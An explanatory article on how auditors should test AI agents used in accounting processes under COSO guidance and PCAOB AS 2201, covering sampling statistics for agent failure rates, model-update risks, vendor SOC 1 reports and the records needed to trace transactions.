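COSO requires more evidence when management relies on an AI output than when it reperforms the work. If management relies on the output, the company must keep the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and show how it resolved exceptions. COSO classes reperformance as non-reliance, even if it covers only a sample.

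This line is too generous for samples. Someone who reperforms 60 of 20,000 matches has independent evidence about those 60, but the company still depends on the agent for the other 19,940. Calling the whole process "non-reliance" could lead a company to keep weaker records even though the work is almost entirely automated.

COSO leaves ordinary segregation of duties in accounting systems to existing guidance, so a company still needs its conflict matrix. For AI, it adds that the person who can configure an agent should not also approve its output.

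### Why auditors test a fixed program lightly

If a matching script passes any invoice within 1% of the order, an auditor can read the rule and then test it with one invoice that is 0.9% too high and another that is 1.1% too high. If the script passes the first and stops the second, the auditor has learned a lot about how it will treat other invoices, because the same code handles all of them. Auditors often test only one example of each type of transaction.

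AS 2201 treats an automated control as generally less risky than a manual one if the company has effective general controls over its IT. Because a fully automated control doesn't break down through human failure, the standard also permits "benchmarking", in which the auditor tests the control in one year and relies on that result in later years. The auditor must still check that the control has not changed and keep testing the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations.

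An agent doesn't get tired or distracted either, but it doesn't fit the other assumptions:

| Assumption behind light testing | Fixed matching script | Matching agent |
|---|---|---|
| The control repeats exactly | The same invoice always gets the same result | The same invoice may get different results |
| The auditor can trace the control to a defined program | The 1% rule is in one place | The result also depends on the model, prompt, tools, earlier messages and retrieved documents |
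| The program is stable | It changes when a programmer changes it | The company may edit the prompt weekly, and the vendor may update the model |
| The auditor can verify that nothing changed | The system records when each program was last compiled | The auditor needs records of every part that affects the result, some of which only the vendor has |

The repeated runs on APEX-Accounting showed that a model can solve a task once and fail it on another attempt, so an auditor can conclude much less from one correct result than they could with a script.

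A company can reduce the variation by fixing the model version and the settings that make its output vary. This helps investigators but doesn't solve the auditor's problem, because an agent that always treats the same invoice in the same way may still treat a slightly different one wrongly. The auditor can work out from the script's rule what it will do with an invoice nobody has tried, but nobody can reliably predict this for an agent by reading its prompt.

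Purchased agents also need different treatment from other purchased software. AS 2201 describes purchased software as a good candidate for benchmarking if the vendor doesn't let customers alter the code, because the code is then unlikely to change. But the vendor of an agent may update the model often, even if customers can't alter it. COSO warns that such changes can happen without visible notice.

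For testing purposes, an agent therefore resembles a clerk more than a script, and the auditor needs a sample of its work. The company can avoid some of this testing through its choice of controls. Under AS 2201, the auditor tests the controls that sufficiently address a risk and can skip redundant ones. If an agent codes the invoices and a fixed program then compares each service period with the order, the auditor can concentrate on the program. If an agent performs the comparison, the agent is the control. (The fixed program works only if the term on the order is right and did not come from the agent's reading of the invoice.)

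### What 60 invoices without a failure prove

AS 2201 doesn't set a sample size. For a manual control that operates many times a day, auditors commonly test 25 to 60 items. For example, an auditor might pick 60 of 20,000 invoices at random, reperform the agent's match on each from the source documents, and find no failures.

If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

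(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

Applied to 20,000 invoices, that is up to roughly 970 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the sample cannot rule out several hundred. Other samples give these limits:

| Invoices tested | Failures found | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Number out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% | about 2,260 |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | about 970 |
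| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | about 1,530 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.5% | about 300 |
| 600 | 0 | 0.5% | about 100 |

An agent that fails on 2% of invoices has about a 30% chance of processing a test sample of 60 without a failure (0.98⁶⁰). Out of 20,000 invoices, it would fail on about 400.

A sample of 60 can still be reasonable audit evidence. A failed control doesn't always produce a wrong entry, since the agent may skip checking the receipt for goods that did arrive. Other controls may catch wrong entries, and the auditor also tests the accounts directly. AS 2201 doesn't require a control to work without any deviation. But 60 clean results would be poor evidence that the agent is 99% accurate.

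The calculation assumes that the same version of the agent matched all 60 invoices. If the company changed the model after the first 40, only 20 results come from the new version, and its failure rate could be as high as 13.9%. The new version matters most for the auditor's opinion on internal control, because that opinion describes the controls at the end of the year. If the model changed every month and the auditor tested a new sample of 60 each time, the auditor would have to reperform 720 matches a year, which would take about 120 hours at ten minutes each.

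A change late in the year is especially awkward because a new control must operate long enough for the auditor to test it. If a company updates its matching agent on 20 December, the auditor may have too little evidence. Stopping optional changes to important agents a month or two before year-end would be sensible.

The auditor can avoid sampling for some checks. If a program checks the arithmetic on all 20,000 invoices, there is no sampling uncertainty about arithmetic errors. The auditor would still need reliable invoice data, and such a program can't determine whether an unusual contract belongs in prepaid expenses.

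### How small deficiencies combine

A control can be deficient in its design or in its operation. The design is deficient if no step compares the extracted service period with the contract, and the operation is deficient if that step exists but someone has switched it off. The auditor judges how serious a deficiency is by how likely a misstatement is to get through and how large it could be. The auditor must also consider deficiencies together if they affect the same account.

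Suppose a company renews 100 software licences on 1 December, each for $120,000 and 12 months, and $1 million is material to its accounts. The extraction agent misreads the service period on ten of them. Each mistake makes December's expense $110,000 too high, as in the original example. The company has planned two controls, a gate after extraction and a search of the contract register at the close. Each catches 80% of the mistakes that reach it, and they miss mistakes independently. On average, the remaining misstatement is:

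| Gate after extraction | Search of contracts | Expense too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | $44,000 |
| Missing | Works | $220,000 |
| Works | Missing | $220,000 |
| Missing | Missing | $1,100,000 |

Neither missing control alone leaves a material misstatement, and the sum of the two separate misstatements, $440,000, also looks immaterial. But when both controls are missing, the misstatement is $1.1 million, because neither is there to compensate for the other. An auditor who assesses the extraction agent and the accruals agent separately could therefore miss a material weakness.

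A third control could compensate for the two deficiencies, but only if it is precise enough. A controller who investigates any change in software expense above $250,000 would probably notice a change of $1.1 million, but one who investigates only changes above $2 million would not. A review with that higher threshold wouldn't reduce the severity of the deficiencies.

A single control deficiency can also affect several agents. If nobody approves model updates and all six processing agents run on the same model, one poor update could affect coding, matching and accruals in the same week. KPMG makes a similar point about agents with a shared "brain". The lack of approval should therefore count as a control deficiency for every account those agents affect, including accounts with no errors so far.

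### Agents that a vendor runs

A company remains responsible for its accounts even when a vendor runs the agents. When an outside service is part of a company's financial reporting, AS 2201 allows the company's auditor to get evidence from a report by the vendor's own auditor, from tests of the company's controls over the vendor's work, or from tests of controls at the vendor.

The usual report is a SOC 1, in which an independent auditor describes and assesses the vendor's controls that matter for its customers' accounts. To show that those controls worked over a period, the report must include tests of their operation as well as a description of their design.

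KPMG warns that a standard SOC 1 report may not cover risks specific to agents. A report on an accounting system might cover who can log in and how the vendor approves software changes, but contain no test of whether the agent posts transactions to the right account. KPMG advises customers to check whether the report covers the agents, either in their own control objectives or in broader ones for the whole system. General AI certifications usually don't fill the gap, because they don't directly address the points in a process where a misstatement can arise.

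The vendor's report can also leave a gap if the model changes after the period it covers. If the report covers the period to 30 September and the vendor replaces the model in November, the report contains no tests of the new model. Under AS 2201, the auditor should ask management about such changes and assess their effect. The company can prepare by requiring notice of model changes in its contract and rerunning its own test invoices after each change. Its independent reperformance of selected invoices also gives the auditor evidence to test, even if the vendor reveals little about its model.

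### Records that connect a payment to its invoice

Under AS 2201, a walkthrough is often the best way for an auditor to understand a process. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the company's documents and systems, and questions the people who handle it. In a chain of agents, there may be nobody to question about a particular step. The agent's explanation is a weak substitute, because even an employee's answers are not sufficient evidence alone. AS 2201 ranks sources of evidence from weakest to strongest as inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and reperformance.

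The company therefore needs records that replace a clerk's memory. COSO recommends an AI "bill of materials" for important processes, with logs of prompts, outputs, system messages, model versions, settings and plugins. To reconstruct the licence transaction across several agents, a company would need roughly the following:

| Record | Use in tracing the licence |
|---|---|
| Original email and PDF, with time of receipt and a digital fingerprint | Confirm that nobody has replaced or altered the invoice |
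| One transaction number shared by all systems | Connect the PDF, order, ledger entries and payment |
| Identity of each agent, the run that started it and the access rights it used | Find out who or what caused each action |
| Model version, settings, prompt and thresholds at the time | Establish which version processed the invoice |
| Everything the agent received, including summaries, stored notes and retrieved documents | See whether the agent had the licence term |
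| Tool calls and the systems' responses, including failed attempts | Find entries that the agent tried, changed or reversed |
| The output, its confidence score and later corrections | Locate the step where the date first became wrong |
| Results of gates, human approvals and reasons for overrides | See which checks ran and what each reviewer saw |
| Journal entry and bank payment numbers | Connect the agents' work to the accounts and the cash |

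As with source data, the agents must not be able to edit these records. Each agent also needs to appear in them under its own identity, not a shared service account.

With six steps for each of 20,000 invoices, the company would have 120,000 sets of these records. COSO accepts that documentation should be proportionate and should not cancel out the efficiency that AI brings. But keeping full records only for invoices that cause trouble is risky, since the misread licence looked normal in December. A company could store each original document and prompt version once and have the individual records refer to them. It should also check how long its vendors keep logs, because an auditor may ask in February about an invoice from the previous March.

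The simplest test is to choose a few transactions and trace them in both directions. A reviewer should be able to get from the $10,000 expense in December back to the PDF, and from the PDF forward to every entry and payment that followed. Tracing forward can also reveal a missing accrual.

### Whether the existing standards are enough

Many accountants would say that agents need no new standards. AS 2201 requires auditors to assess whether controls would prevent or detect a material misstatement, whatever technology performs them. Auditors have always tested controls performed by people, whose work varies. A clerk may code two identical invoices differently, and nobody can inspect the clerk's reasoning, just as nobody can inspect an agent's. Auditors therefore sample the clerk's work, consider the clerk's competence and look for a second control, and they can do the same with an agent.

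COSO takes much the same view, calling the 2013 framework a durable foundation and presenting its new guidance as a way to apply that framework. New rules for a particular technology could also become outdated quickly. For example, a standard written for the agents of 2024 would already suit those of late 2026 poorly.

This argument is right on the main principles. For example, auditors test agents too lightly when they apply only part of AS 2201. They may decide that agents are low risk because they are "automated", without checking the conditions for benchmarking, which a frequently updated agent doesn't meet.

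The comparison with a clerk has limits, though. Ten copies of one agent may all make the same mistake, while ten clerks might make different ones. An agent's behavior can also change overnight after a vendor's update, which is unusual for a clerk. Existing standards let auditors consider both differences but give little guidance on how much more testing is necessary.

COSO suggests that what counts as a "control failure" may have to change. It expects companies to set tolerances for several measures, such as accuracy, data leakage and the pace of model changes, instead of using a single pass-or-fail test. AS 2201 leaves some room for this because a control can have deviations and still be effective. But a 2% tolerance could be harmless for office supplies but material for annual licences, so a company can't use one figure for the whole chain.

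The PCAOB's staff could settle most of these points through guidance, without a new standard. They could explain when a change of prompt or model creates a new control, how much testing each version needs, and what evidence an auditor should expect from a vendor. Until they do, management and the auditor should agree on answers early in the year, while there is still time to collect any missing records or test a larger sample.
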